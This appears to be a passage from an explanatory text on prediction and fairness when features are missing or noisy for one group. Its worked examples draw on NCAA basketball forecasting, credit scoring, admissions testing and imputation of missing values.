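The gaps differ from one archive to another. Stathead, a sports statistics service, has men's game scores from 1949–50 onward but women's only from 2002–03. Its box scores, however, start in 2002–03 for women and 2010–11 for men. According to Google's *One Shining AI Moment*, the data set for an earlier Kaggle competition included every play since 2009 for both sexes. Information missing from one file may therefore have been recorded elsewhere.

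### Women's games are easier to predict

Kaggle's medal results suggest that predictions had lower errors on the women's games than on the men's, despite the smaller amount of data for the women's games. Until 2022 Kaggle ran separate competitions for the two tournaments and scored entries by log loss. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) lists the log loss needed for each medal. It has no figures for 2020 because the NCAA cancelled both tournaments during the pandemic.

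| Year | Men, gold | Women, gold | Men, bronze | Women, bronze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.438 | 0.340 | 0.461 | 0.374 |
| 2021 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.601 | 0.453 |
| 2022 | 0.585 | 0.413 | 0.611 | 0.436 |

A forecaster who gave the eventual winner a 71% chance in every game would have a log loss of 0.340, and one who gave the winner 65% would have a log loss of about 0.438. In all three years, the score that won gold in the men's competition would not have won bronze in the women's.

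These are cut-offs for the best entries, not average losses, and they depend partly on how many people entered and how lucky the leaders were. Entrants could also use information from outside Kaggle's files. Goto and colleagues based their entries on betting odds, which can reflect whatever gamblers know about a team, including its coach. They won two silver medals and a gold in the women's competitions of those three years, and none in the men's. The cut-offs are good evidence that women's games were easier to predict, but weak evidence of how well anyone could predict them from Kaggle's more limited women's files alone.

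*March Machine Learning Mania 2026* is a better test because it applies the same simple model to both tournaments. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. For each season from 2021 to 2025, the competitor trained it only on earlier seasons. With a short list of 13 features, the Brier score was 0.200 for men's games and 0.143 for women's games.

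The likely reason is that women's teams differ more in strength. Johnstone and Nettleton (2022), in *Using Conformal Win Probability to Predict the Winners of the Cancelled 2020* NCAA tournaments, rated teams from the 2019–20 season with the same model for both sexes:

margin = home advantage + strength of home team − strength of away team + random error.

The strongest women's team, Baylor, had an estimated strength of 40.7 points, and the strongest men's team, Kansas, had 25.3. Johnstone and Nettleton took this as a sign that the gap between strong and weak teams was much larger in the women's game. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the model measures strength relative to an arbitrary baseline team. But differences between teams in the same tournament do not depend on the baseline, and they support the same conclusion, at least among the best teams. On a neutral court,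 the top team would be expected to beat the tenth by 14.9 points in the women's tournament and by 7.2 in the men's.

Suppose the random error in the margin has a standard deviation of 11 points for both sexes (an invented figure). The stronger team then wins 91% of the time in the women's game and 74% in the men's. Even a forecaster who knew these probabilities exactly would have an average log loss of 0.30 for the women's game and 0.57 for the men's. The men's games have more noise, in the sense used in the earlier section on splitting a gap.

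Sharp writes in *Applied Bracketeering* that he wanted to adapt a method for the men's tournament to the women's in 2017, but a "relative dearth of data" prevented him from building a predictive model. He also found that the women's tournament had few upsets, so a forecaster could do well without a model. Picking the better seed in every game scored 94 points under a common scoring system, while Barack Obama's published picks scored 85.

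### Why comparing men with women does not give the cost

It would be wrong to conclude from the lower loss on women's games that the absent columns don't matter. Let M be the loss on men's games and W the loss on women's games, when only the men's data includes coaches and rankings. Let W* be the loss on women's games if the same columns existed for them. Then

W − M = (W − W*) + (W* − M).

The first bracket is how much the missing columns worsen the predictions. The second is the gap that would remain if both tournaments had the same columns, and it includes the difference in noise. An evaluation by group measures only the left-hand side.

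*March Machine Learning Mania 2026* also reports results for a longer list of 74 features, which included the men-only rankings and coaching data. With that list, the Brier score was 0.146 for women and 0.199 for men, a difference of −0.053. If the missing columns raised the women's score by 0.002, the gap without that effect would be −0.055. If they raised it by 0.020, the gap would be −0.073. Both possibilities fit the results equally well, and testing the model on more games would not distinguish them.

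The same reasoning applies when the group with the missing column has the higher error. If women's games had been harder to predict, the cause could have been more evenly matched teams rather than the lack of coaching data.

### Removing the feature from the men's data

A forecaster can estimate how much the missing feature worsens predictions by removing it from the men's data, where it is recorded. The forecaster trains one model on men's games with the feature and another without it, then compares their losses on held-out men's games. Because both models are tested on the same games, the difference in noise between men's and women's basketball does not affect the comparison.

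Habib tested other features this way, but on men's and women's games together and without coach win rate. The invented results below show how the test could work for the men-only features.

| Men-only features in the model | Log loss on men's games (invented) |
|---|---|
| Rankings and coaches | 0.540 |
| Rankings only | 0.543 |
| Coaches only | 0.550 |
| Neither | 0.562 |

Removing the coaching data worsens the model's score by only 0.003 if the model still has the rankings, but by 0.012 if it doesn't. Successful coaches tend to have highly ranked teams, so much of the information in the two features overlaps. Kaggle's women's files have neither feature, so 0.012 is the relevant figure for coaching data. Removing only the coaching data from the men's files would underestimate how much the missing data worsens women's forecasts.

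Suppose the loss on women's games is 0.410 with neither feature. Adding coaching data would then bring it down to an estimated 0.398, and adding both features would bring it down to 0.388. The equation above becomes

−0.130 = 0.022 − 0.152.

The women's games have a loss 0.130 lower than the men's, even though the missing columns add 0.022 to it.

The model has to be retrained after the feature is removed so that it can make more use of Elo ratings and seeds, as it would have to for women. Replacing the coaching data with a constant in a model already trained with it would usually hurt predictions more, because the weights on the other features would stay the same. It is also better to train on only 961 of the men's games, the number available for women, since a feature may help less when there are few examples to learn its weight from.

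An increase of 0.012 in average loss is small enough to arise by chance, so the forecaster should compare the two models on the same games. If the per-game differences in loss have a standard deviation of 0.10 across 335 test games, about five men's tournaments, the standard error is 0.10/√335, or 0.0055. The 95% interval for the increase then runs from 0.001 to 0.023. If the forecaster instead tested each model on a different set of 335 games, and losses had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.039, too large to detect an increase of 0.012.

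All of this assumes that the feature would improve forecasts as much for women as for men, and there are reasons to doubt that. The outcome of a game between very unequal teams is already close to certain, so extra information can improve the forecast less. If coaching data reduced the loss by the same proportion in both tournaments, about 2%, the loss for women would fall by 0.009 instead of 0.012. But coaches might differ more in the women's game, which would make their records more informative.

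A forecaster can check the assumption by repeating the test with features that exist for both sexes, such as Elo ratings. The forecaster removes the ratings from the men's data and then from the women's, retraining each time. If prediction loss rises by similar amounts, it becomes more plausible that coaching data would also help about equally. If removing the ratings raises the loss only half as much for women, the forecaster has reason to lower the estimate for coaching data.

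Finding the missing data for some of the women's games is better still, and for rankings it would not take long. *Predicting March Madness I* (2026) describes how an amateur forecaster used an automated browser to collect the NCAA's official rankings for men and women from its statistics website. The download took about 20 minutes, although matching the team names to those in the box scores required tedious work by hand. These rankings would fill only part of the gap, because they come from a single system while Kaggle's men's file combines many, but they would let a forecaster measure directly how much a ranking improves predictions of women's games.

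Often no such source exists. The bank in the first section could retrain its model without the credit histories of its long-standing customers and measure how much worse the model predicts their defaults. But recent immigrants may differ from those customers in income, age and type of work, and their borrowing abroad may have followed different rules. The test would still give the bank a starting estimate, but the estimate would rest on a less secure assumption than in basketball.

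### What to do with the column

A forecaster who cannot fill in the column for women's games can drop it for both tournaments, which is the simplest choice. Another option is to keep the column, enter the same constant for every women's game, and add a flag showing which tournament each game belongs to. A third is to fit separate models and include the column only in the men's model.

An invented example shows how these choices affect each group. Suppose that in both tournaments

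expected margin = 2 × rating difference + 1 × coach difference,

with each difference measured in standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5 between them. A one-point advantage in rating then goes with an average advantage of half a point in coaching. If a model does not have the coaching data, its best weight for the rating is 2.5, because the rating also has to stand in for the coach. With the coaching data, the best weight is 2.

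Now suppose that 60% of the training games are men's, and that a single model is trained on all the games with the coach difference set to zero for every women's game. The best weight for the rating is 2 in men's games and 2.5 in women's games, but the model's fitted weight is about 2.24, which is wrong for both. The table gives the increase in mean squared error over a model that has both features, assuming unlimited training examples.

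| Choice | Men's games | Women's games |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the column for everyone | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Constant and flag, one set of weights | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Separate models | 0 | 0.75 |

The missing information adds 0.75 to the loss on the women's games under every option, and no choice of model can recover that information. Dropping the column makes the men's predictions worse and improves the women's only relative to the model with shared weights. In the basketball example from the previous subsection, the men's games already have the higher loss, so removing both men-only features would widen the difference between the tournaments from 0.130 to 0.152.

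The flag does not correct the shared weight. In a model that simply adds up its features, a flag raises or lowers all the women's predictions by the same amount, but the error here is too little weight on the rating. In *March Machine Learning Mania 2026*, there is almost no need for such a shift. The competitor listed the two teams in each game by identification number, so the first team won about half the time in both tournaments (50.0% for men and 50.5% for women). To correct the weights, the model would need to combine the flag with each of the other features. Neural networks and decision trees can learn such combinations, but only from the women's games.

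The competitor's results are consistent with this problem. The model used a single set of weights and filled each blank with the column's median. 

When the number of features grew from 13 to 74, the Brier score improved slightly for men's games, from 0.19996 to 0.19944, but got worse for women's games, from 0.14306 to 0.14625. This is only weak evidence against shared weights, because many other features were added at the same time and the women's score is based on about 330 games. An average of the two models' forecasts, with slightly more weight on the 13-feature model, did better overall than either model alone.

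Separate models avoid the compromise, but they leave only 961 games for training the women's model. By the formula in the previous section, estimating 50 weights from those games adds about 50/961, or 5%, to a linear model's squared error. Training on all 2,410 games would add about 2%. If the columns that both tournaments share have similar effects in each, a forecaster can avoid the compromise and still train the women's model on all the games, using only the shared columns. The men's model would be trained on men's games with every column. In the invented example, the best weight for the rating without coaching data is 2.5 in both tournaments, so the men's games would help to estimate the women's weight without distorting it.

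## Measurements that are less informative for one group

A feature can be missing for a whole group, as in Kaggle's files, which have no coaching records for women's teams. More often, a feature is recorded for everyone but is less informative for one group, as creatinine is for frail patients. The effect on people depends on how someone uses the predictions, and is clearest when an employer, university or lender accepts everyone whose estimate is above a cut-off.

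### Selecting people on a noisy score

Suppose that ability follows the same normal distribution in groups A and B, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A selector sees only a test score, which is a person's ability plus a random measurement error. The error has a variance of 0.25 in A and 1 in B. Since a very high score is usually partly luck, the best estimate of ability is closer to the average than the score is:

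estimate = score × 1/(1 + error variance).

Evaluators apply the same shrinkage to the scores of small groups. The multiplier is 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, so a score of 1.5 leads to an estimate of 1.2 for someone in A and 0.75 in B.

Stronger shrinkage leaves B's estimates clustered more tightly around zero, with a variance of 0.5 compared with 0.8 for A. A cut-off of 1 on estimated ability therefore admits about 13% of A and 8% of B. A cut-off of −1 reverses the order, admitting 87% of A and 92% of B. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) cites a general result that a selector using the best estimates will under-represent the noisier group whenever it admits fewer than half of the candidates.

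The loss falls on the most able members of B. The table gives each person's chance of admission at a cut-off of 1.

| True ability | Chance in A | Chance in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 31% | 16% |
| 2 (top 2.3%) | 93% | 50% |

The people admitted from B also have a lower average ability, 1.32 against 1.45. Someone who studied only the successful candidates might wrongly conclude that the selector had favoured B.

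Ranking people by their raw scores would not solve the problem. Measurement error spreads B's scores out more, so a cut-off of 1 on the raw score admits 24% of B and 19% of A. But luck contributes more to B's high scores, so the average ability of those admitted is 0.92 in B and 1.29 in A.

Edmund Phelps set out this idea in 1972, in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*. Economists call it statistical discrimination, because the unequal treatment comes from poor information and doesn't require hostility. In Phelps's model, an employer pays each worker a wage equal to the productivity the employer expects based on the worker's test score.

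*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes an objection that Aigner and Cain raised in 1977. Under Phelps's assumptions, average pay is the same in both groups, because less able members of B gain as much as able members lose. Aigner and Cain therefore denied that the model described economic discrimination. They were right about average pay in that model, but their argument does not apply to decisions with a cut-off.

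It also fails if employers use the score to assign jobs. In *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination* (2018), Chambers and Echenique consider a firm that sees the score before it gives the worker a task. Suppose a worker's output equals their ability in a demanding job and is zero in a routine one, and the firm gives the demanding job to anyone whose estimated ability is above zero. Average output, and therefore average pay, is then 0.36 in group A and 0.28 in group B, although the groups are equally able. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) derives the general condition for such differences from Blackwell's theorem, which Wang and colleagues used to calculate their fairness frontier.

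### When the measurement error is the same for everyone

Equally accurate measurements do not remove the problem. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) showed that equal measurement error produces a gap if the groups' distributions differ, even with unlimited data and the same relation between features and outcome in both groups.

In their example, the model has to predict a quantity z from a measurement x, which is z plus an error with a variance of 1. In the green group z has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and in the orange group it has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. The green group is twice as common. (One line of the paper states the reverse, but the published figures work only this way round.) The overall mean is then 2, and the overall variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between their means, 2/3 + 2 = 8/3.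 The best straight line through all the data has

slope = (8/3)/(8/3 + 1) = 8/11

intercept = 2 × (1 − 8/11) = 6/11.

The line shrinks every prediction towards the overall mean of 2. For the orange group, the average prediction is 8/11 × 4 + 6/11 = 38/11, or about 3.45, but the true average is 4, so the average residual (truth minus prediction) is 6/11. For the green group, the average prediction is 14/11 and the true average is 1, so the average residual is −3/11. If z were knowledge of a subject and x an exam mark, the model would systematically underestimate the stronger group's knowledge and overestimate the weaker group's.

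For a single feature, the difference between the two average residuals is

β × (difference in group means) × error variance/(error variance + overall variance of z),

where β is the true slope. Here that is 1 × 3 × 3/11 = 9/11. The number of examples does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them would not help.

A developer can correct the averages by adding group membership as a feature. The model then fits two parallel lines, 0.6 + 0.4x for the green group and 2.4 + 0.4x for the orange group.

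| | Without group membership | With group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Average residual, green | −0.27 | 0 |
| Average residual, orange | 0.55 | 0 |
| Mean squared error, green | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Mean squared error, orange | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Difference in average prediction for the same z | 0 | 1.8 |

Both groups get more accurate predictions, and the gap in squared error shrinks from 0.26 to 0.18. A gap remains because z varies more in the orange group. Even a separate line for each group, with its own slope, would leave errors of 0.33 and 0.50.

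The last row of the table shows the drawback. For two people whose true z is 2.5, the model predicts on average 1.6 for the one in the green group and 3.4 for the one in the orange group, so it judges each of them partly by their group. Khani and Liang measure this effect by comparing a person's prediction with the one the same person would get in the other group, and acknowledge that many researchers doubt whether that comparison makes sense for race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders from using race in a credit score.

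Using group membership also makes the model slower to adapt. If the two groups came to have the same distribution, a model without group membership would immediately stop underrating one relative to the other, while a model with it would lose the old difference only gradually as new data accumulated. After nine new batches of data, each as large as the original, about a tenth of the difference would remain.

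Khani and Liang tested the theory on three data sets, covering crime rates in 1,994 American communities, the final grades of 20,798 law students, and those of 649 secondary school pupils. They added the same amount of random error to every feature except group membership and refitted a linear model 100 times. The table covers the models that did not use group membership.

| Data and groups | Difference in mean outcome (standard deviations) | Gap in average residual | Gap in squared error |
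|---|---|---|---|
| Communities, by race | 1.10 | grew | grew |
| Law students, by race | 0.87 | grew | grew |
| School pupils, by sex | 0.26 | grew | did not grow |
| Law students, by sex | 0.005 | did not grow | did not grow |

Adding group membership to the model kept the gap in average residuals at zero throughout, but wherever the group means differed, the model relied more on group membership as measurement error increased. Among law students, adding group membership also stopped the gap in squared error by race from growing. These results fit the formulas well, even though real grades and crime rates do not follow a perfectly linear rule. They show how extra error affects a gap, but not how much of the original gap came from measurement error.

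### Short credit histories

A credit score is a noisy measurement of how likely someone is to repay a loan. Lenders have less data to base it on when an applicant has borrowed little and so has what they call a thin file. Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied the consequences in *How Costly is Noise?*, using credit records for 50 million Americans linked to property deeds and marketing data.

Nobody can observe whether a rejected mortgage applicant would have repaid, so the researchers instead checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on another loan, such as a credit card, in the next two years. This is a rough substitute. Among people who got a mortgage, it identified only 35% of those who later defaulted on that mortgage.

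Blattner and Nelson measured the accuracy of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, as the chance that it ranks a random applicant who does not default above a random one who does. This chance was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, about 7% lower. It was 0.787 for applicants in the lowest quarter by income, about 9% lower than the 0.868 for everyone else. Blattner and Nelson estimated minority status from names and addresses, which may somewhat distort the first gap.

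They then tested whether the scoring model caused the gap. Using the records of 364,979 applicants, they trained their own models, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. If a single model for everyone had been fitting minority applicants badly, training a separate model for them or giving their records more weight should have narrowed the gap.

| XGBoost model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap by minority status | Gap by income |
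|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| Separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| Groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

Neither change made much difference, and the same was true of a simpler model with 35 features. Blattner and Nelson concluded that the model's contribution to the gap is negligible and that the problem is in the records.

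The credit files support that conclusion. VantageScore's accuracy rose from 0.72 for people with one or two accounts to 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Accuracy was also lower for people who had defaulted before. Blattner and Nelson sorted the files into nine types by thickness, past default and whether they included a mortgage. Group differences in the mix of types explained 46% of the accuracy gap by minority status and 53% of the gap by income.

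The other half of the gap is harder to explain. It appears mostly among people with no past default, for whom the scores have to predict a first one. Among applicants with thin files and no past default, accuracy was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants, a gap of 0.075. Among those with thin files and a serious default, the figures were 0.688 and 0.665, a gap of 0.023.

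Some lenders, such as payday lenders, do not report to the main credit bureaus, which may contribute to the gap, but the gap did not shrink when Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records to their models. Another possible reason is that minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes, which would make their defaults harder to predict from any credit history. If so, adding more credit history to their files would not close this part of the gap.

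To estimate the value of better information, Blattner and Nelson modeled a mortgage lender that shrinks noisy signals in the same way as the selector above. To calibrate the model, they needed the default risk of applicants who were only just approved. Banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their record in poorer areas, so Blattner and Nelson estimated this risk from how often the extra borrowers defaulted. They estimated that the standard deviation of the error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. They then simulated a market in which scores were equally precise for both groups.

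| | Approved now | Approved with equally precise scores |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 37.4% | 45.4% |
| Non-minority | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Low income | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Higher income | 53.5% | 53.5% |

The gap by minority status falls by about half, from 17.1 points to 9.1. As in the selection example, most minority applicants are below the cut-off, so more informative scores lift more of them above it. The gap by income barely changes, although the paper's summary refers to halving disparities for disadvantaged groups in general. Low-income applicants' scores were only about 1.2 times as noisy, and better scores also identified risky borrowers whom lenders had been approving by mistake. The evidence for low-income applicants is also weaker, because the regulators' examinations had a less reliable effect on lending to them.

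The simulation leaves out interest rates and how lenders would obtain the better information. People usually build a credit history by borrowing, so a rejection can leave an applicant with little history and make another rejection more likely.

Bank account records can help get around this problem because they show income and spending even for people who have never borrowed. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), a study by the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, compared several models on new credit accounts that Americans opened in 2018 and 2019. A machine learning model with both credit bureau and bank account data made the best predictions overall and in every subgroup. It also approved the most people overall, and in most subgroups, at most levels of risk.

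The potential reach is large. FinRegLab estimates that roughly half of American consumers may struggle to get affordable credit, either because they have little credit history or because they have had payment problems. There is similar evidence for firms. *Sharpening the Focus* (Howell and Matsumoto, 2025) covers more than 38,000 small business loans from two online lenders. FinRegLab, which published the study, reports that bank account data helped particularly with young companies.

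Predictions can improve in every subgroup without narrowing the gaps, because accuracy may rise just as much for people who already had good scores. The consumer study also measured repayment only among people who had obtained credit. It is good evidence that bank records contain useful information that credit files lack, but weaker evidence about applicants whom lenders turn away.

### Dropping an admissions test

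If a measurement is noisy or hard to obtain, an institution can stop asking for it. American universities have argued for years about whether to do this with the SAT and ACT, the standard admissions tests. The University of California stopped considering the scores, while the Massachusetts Institute of Technology dropped its requirement during the pandemic and reinstated it in 2022. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) built a model that includes the main argument on each side in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*.

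The argument for dropping the test is that some able students never take it. Garg and colleagues cite Joshua Hyman's finding that for every ten poor students who take the SAT or ACT and score well enough for college, another five would score that well but take neither test. The argument for keeping it is that a college may know little else about an applicant from an unfamiliar school, because that school's grades and teachers' letters are harder to interpret than those from schools that send applicants every year.

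In the model, a college sees several measurements of each applicant, weights each one by its precision (1 divided by its error variance), and shrinks the result towards the average. If ability is distributed as before and the measurements have a total precision of P, the estimates have a variance of P/(1 + P). Each added measurement increases P, which raises this variance most where P is small.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and the college has places for 10% of all students. School records have an error variance of 0.25 in A and 1 in B, as in the selection example, and a test has an error variance of 0.5 in both. For students who take it, the test raises the variance of the ability estimates from 0.80 to 0.86 in A and from 0.50 to 0.75 in B. Everyone in A can take the test, but only some students in B can, and their access doesn't depend on their ability.

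| Policy | B's share of places | Average ability of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 37% | 1.42 |
| Test required, all of B can take it | 46% | 1.57 |
| Test required, 67% of B can take it | 37% | 1.50 |
| Test required, 40% of B can take it | 26% | 1.44 |
| Test required, 20% of B can take it | 15% | 1.37 |

If more than about two thirds of group B can take the test, requiring it gives B more places and raises the average ability of the students admitted. If fewer than about 35% can, dropping the test does both. Between those limits, dropping it gives B more places but lowers the average ability of the students admitted.

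Garg and colleagues prove that there is one such threshold for B's share of places and another for the average ability of the students admitted from each group. Both thresholds depend on how informative the other measurements are. If everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average ability of the students admitted from both groups. Dropping the test can still raise B's share if it is much more informative about A than about B, because the test then adds to A's advantage.

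These results assume that the college knows how precise each measurement is in each group and, if the test underrates group B, corrects for that. A real college would do both imperfectly. Garg and colleagues treat their results as a limit on what even an ideal college could achieve.

They also ran simulations based on students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997. They measured ability by a student's average grade after the first year, and group B came from less privileged high schools. Class rank predicted later grades less well in B than in A, while the test predicted them slightly better in B. The simulated college had 1,000 places and 10,000 applicants. Half the applicants were in B, and 40% of B took the test.

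| Other information | Who in B takes the test | B's share, with test | B's share, without | Average grade, with test | Average grade, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank | a random 40% | 23.7% | 35.7% | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| Class rank | those who expect it to pay off | 40.8% | 35.7% | 3.42 | 3.33 |
| First-year college grades | a random 40% | 29.4% | 52.4% | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| First-year college grades | those who expect it to pay off | 52.5% | 52.4% | 3.76 | 3.74 |

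Dropping the test helped on both measures only when the college had good information from other sources and the barrier to taking it kept out strong and weak students alike. When students could weigh the cost of the test against their chances, those who skipped it were mostly people the college would have rejected anyway, so the requirement excluded few students the college wanted. The case for dropping a test therefore depends on which students don't take it, as well as how many.

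The simulations illustrate these possibilities but do not establish which policy Texas or anywhere else should adopt. Almost every applicant in the real data had a test score, so Garg and colleagues had to simulate the barrier. They also had later grades only for students the university had already admitted.

Evidence from graduate admissions suggests that test requirements can substantially deter applicants. After the University of California, Berkeley, stopped requiring the GRE, total graduate applications rose by 19% compared with the 2019–20 cycle, and doctoral applications from under-represented minorities rose by 42%. The pandemic may account for some of the increase, and a larger pool does not by itself show how many strong applicants the test had deterred.

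A college's best testing policy can also depend on its competitors. Garg and colleagues simulated two colleges, one of which every student preferred. When the test cost students little, both colleges did best by requiring it. When it cost a lot, both dropped it, even though the preferred college would have admitted stronger students if both had kept it. The less popular college gained by dropping its requirement, and many students then decided the test wasn't worth taking just to apply to the preferred college.

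Making the test easier to take avoids the choice between information and access. Several American states have made the SAT or ACT compulsory in public schools, paid the fee and held the test at more convenient times. In the worked example, extending the test from 40% of B to everyone would raise B's share of places from 26% to 46% and the average ability of those admitted from 1.44 to 1.57.

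## Missing values and the ways of filling them in

If a college makes an admissions test optional, some applicants leave the score blank. Most models need a value in every cell, so developers either delete the incomplete rows or replace each blank with an estimate, a method called imputation. The simplest estimate is the average of the recorded values. It can be close to the truth for one group and far from it for another, depending on how many blanks each group has and why the values are missing.

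### Why values are missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance that a value is missing. A hospital, for example, may lack a blood test result for some of its patients.

| Pattern | What the chance of a blank depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | nothing about the patient | the laboratory loses one tube in ten |
| Missing at random | only values that the hospital recorded | doctors order the test less often for young patients, and age is on record |
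| Missing not at random | the missing value itself, or something else unrecorded | doctors order the test for patients who look ill, and nobody writes down how a patient looked |

Values are "missing at random" when a hospital can correct for the pattern of blanks using the data it has. The name is confusing, because the blanks may still be far more common among the young than the old. When values are "missing not at random", the hospital's data isn't enough to make that correction. The recorded data alone cannot show which pattern applies, because telling them apart would require the missing values.

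*Fairness without Imputation* (Jeong, Wang and Calmon, 2022) showed that whether an answer is missing can be unrelated to the true answer within each group but related to it in the population as a whole. In its example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. The true answer is yes for 10% of group A and 90% of group B, and the answer is missing for 10% of A and 90% of B. Within each group, yes and no answers are equally likely to be missing, but in the combined population yes answers are missing more often because most of them come from group B.

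In the whole population, half of people's true answers are yes, and half of all answers are missing. If whether an answer is missing were unrelated to whether it is yes, 25% of people would have a missing yes. The actual figure is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 41%. Only 18% of the recorded answers are yes, so a developer who filled the blanks with the most common recorded answer would fill them all with no, which would be wrong for nearly everyone in group B whose answer is missing.

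Missing answers can also differ from recorded ones within each group but match them overall. In another of their examples, 75% of one group's recorded answers are yes, but only 33% of its missing ones are. In the other group, 33% of the recorded answers and 75% of the missing ones are yes. Across both groups, half of the recorded answers and half of the missing answers are yes, so a check that ignored group membership would miss the differences.

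Jeong and colleagues studied an American survey that followed more than 23,000 students from 944 high schools. In the part that parents answered, missing values were generally 6 to 7 percentage points more common for under-represented minority students (Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander) than for White and Asian students, though the difference varied a lot by question.

| Missing answers | White and Asian students | Under-represented minority students |
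|---|---|---|
| Student's identification with mathematics | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Student's confidence in mathematics | 14.0% | 20.1% |
| Main caregiver's education | 22.8% | 29.8% |
| Second caregiver's education | 35.8% | 51.0% |

The researchers attribute the large difference in the last row to single-parent families, which are more common among the minority students. If they are right, some of these blanks have no true value, and imputation fills in a value for a parent who is not in the family. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) gives a similar example from health surveys. People who have not been ill are supposed to skip the question about how quickly they got care, so an estimate of their answer would be meaningless.

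### The gap in imputation error

Where a true value does exist, the imputation error is the squared difference between that value and the estimate, averaged over a group's blanks. Suppose that group A has 900 people, a mean of 10 and 10% of its values missing, while group B has 100 people, a mean of 6 and 50% missing. The variance is 4 in both groups, and the blanks are completely random within each group. If the developer fills every blank with the same number, then

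imputation error in a group = variance + (number used − group mean)².

There are 810 recorded values from A and 50 from B, so the mean of all 860 is 9.77. That is almost exactly right for A but far too high for B.

| Number used to fill the blanks | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all recorded values (9.77) | 4.1 | 18.2 | 14.1 |
| Best single number for the missing cells (8.57) | 6.0 | 10.6 | 4.6 |
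| Each group's own mean (10 and 6) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The number in the second row weights the group means by each group's share of the blanks. Group A has 90 of the 140 blanks and group B has 50, which gives (90 × 10 + 50 × 6)/140 = 8.57. Jeong and colleagues derive a formula for the gap that remains when a developer uses this number:

gap = | (q_B − q_A)(m_A − m_B)² + Var_A − Var_B |,

where q is a group's share of the blanks, m its mean and Var its variance. Here that is (0.357 − 0.643) × 16, or 4.6 in absolute terms. (Their text calls the best number the population mean, which would be 9.6, but their proof uses the weighting above.) The formula also shows that a gap can arise between groups with identical means and equally many blanks, if the values in one of them are more spread out.

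Anyone who can calculate 8.57 already knows the group means and could fill in the missing values with those instead. The single number is still useful when a model can't use a person's group at the time of prediction, either because the law forbids it or because group labels are missing.

B's prediction errors can be larger than A's even when the imputation errors are equal, because B has blanks five times as often. If the outcome equals the feature plus noise, and the model gives the feature a weight of 1, each blank adds its imputation error to the squared error of the prediction. Filling with group means then adds 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to A's average error and 0.5 × 4 = 2 to B's, a gap of 1.6. The gap is 8.7 if the developer uses the mean of all recorded values.

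A developer could reduce the remaining gap by predicting each missing value from the person's other features. This multiplies the variance of the error by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between predicted and true values. With a correlation of 0.8 in both groups, that variance falls from 4 to 1.44, and the gap in prediction error falls from 1.6 to about 0.6. But the correlation may be lower in B, because the developer has to estimate the relationship between the features from B's 50 recorded values or use the one found in A.

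### Changing the method after training

A model learns its weights from data that someone has already filled in, and its users may fill in new data differently. The developer may not have documented the method, or may have withheld the training averages to protect people's privacy. Jeong and colleagues prove that, if blanks are completely random within each group,

gap in use ≤ gap with the training method + K × Σ p × D,

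where the sum runs over the groups and K is the largest possible loss. For each group, p is the share of people with a blank, and D is the total variation distance between the filled-in records (with their outcomes) that the two methods produce for those people. For error rates, K is 1. With blanks for 10% of A and 50% of B and a distance of 0.2 in both, the change of method can add up to 0.02 + 0.10, or 12 percentage points.

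This is an upper limit, and the case that reaches it is contrived. A feature is missing for everyone in both groups, everyone's true outcome is "no", and the model predicts "yes" whenever the feature is at least 0.5. Filling in 0 during training makes every prediction right. If users then fill in 1 for one group and 0 for the other, every prediction for the first group is wrong, and the gap rises from 0 to 100 points. Storing the fill values with the model avoids the problem.

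The paper also proves that no imputation method is acceptable for every family of models. A method is acceptable for a family if some model in that family is both accurate and nearly equal across groups on the filled-in data. The theorem is less informative than it sounds, because one of the two families in the proof ignores the missing feature and fails whatever value the developer fills in.

The paper's experiments are better evidence that the best way to fill in missing values depends on the task. One existing method for reducing gaps did slightly better on the Adult census data when the researchers filled blanks using each person's nearest neighbours, but much better on the COMPAS data when they used plain averages.

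### Hospital records and group averages

Filling each group with its own average removed the gap in the worked example because the blanks within each group were random. In medicine, blanks are seldom random. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, describe how care determines what the records contain. People with poor access to care have fewer test results. Guidelines can also fit one group better than another. Women with heart failure more often report fatigue and men more often report chest pain, so a guideline based on chest pain will leave more blanks for women. Doctors also tend to record what they expect to matter. For instance, general practitioners are more likely to note the weight of underweight or overweight patients.

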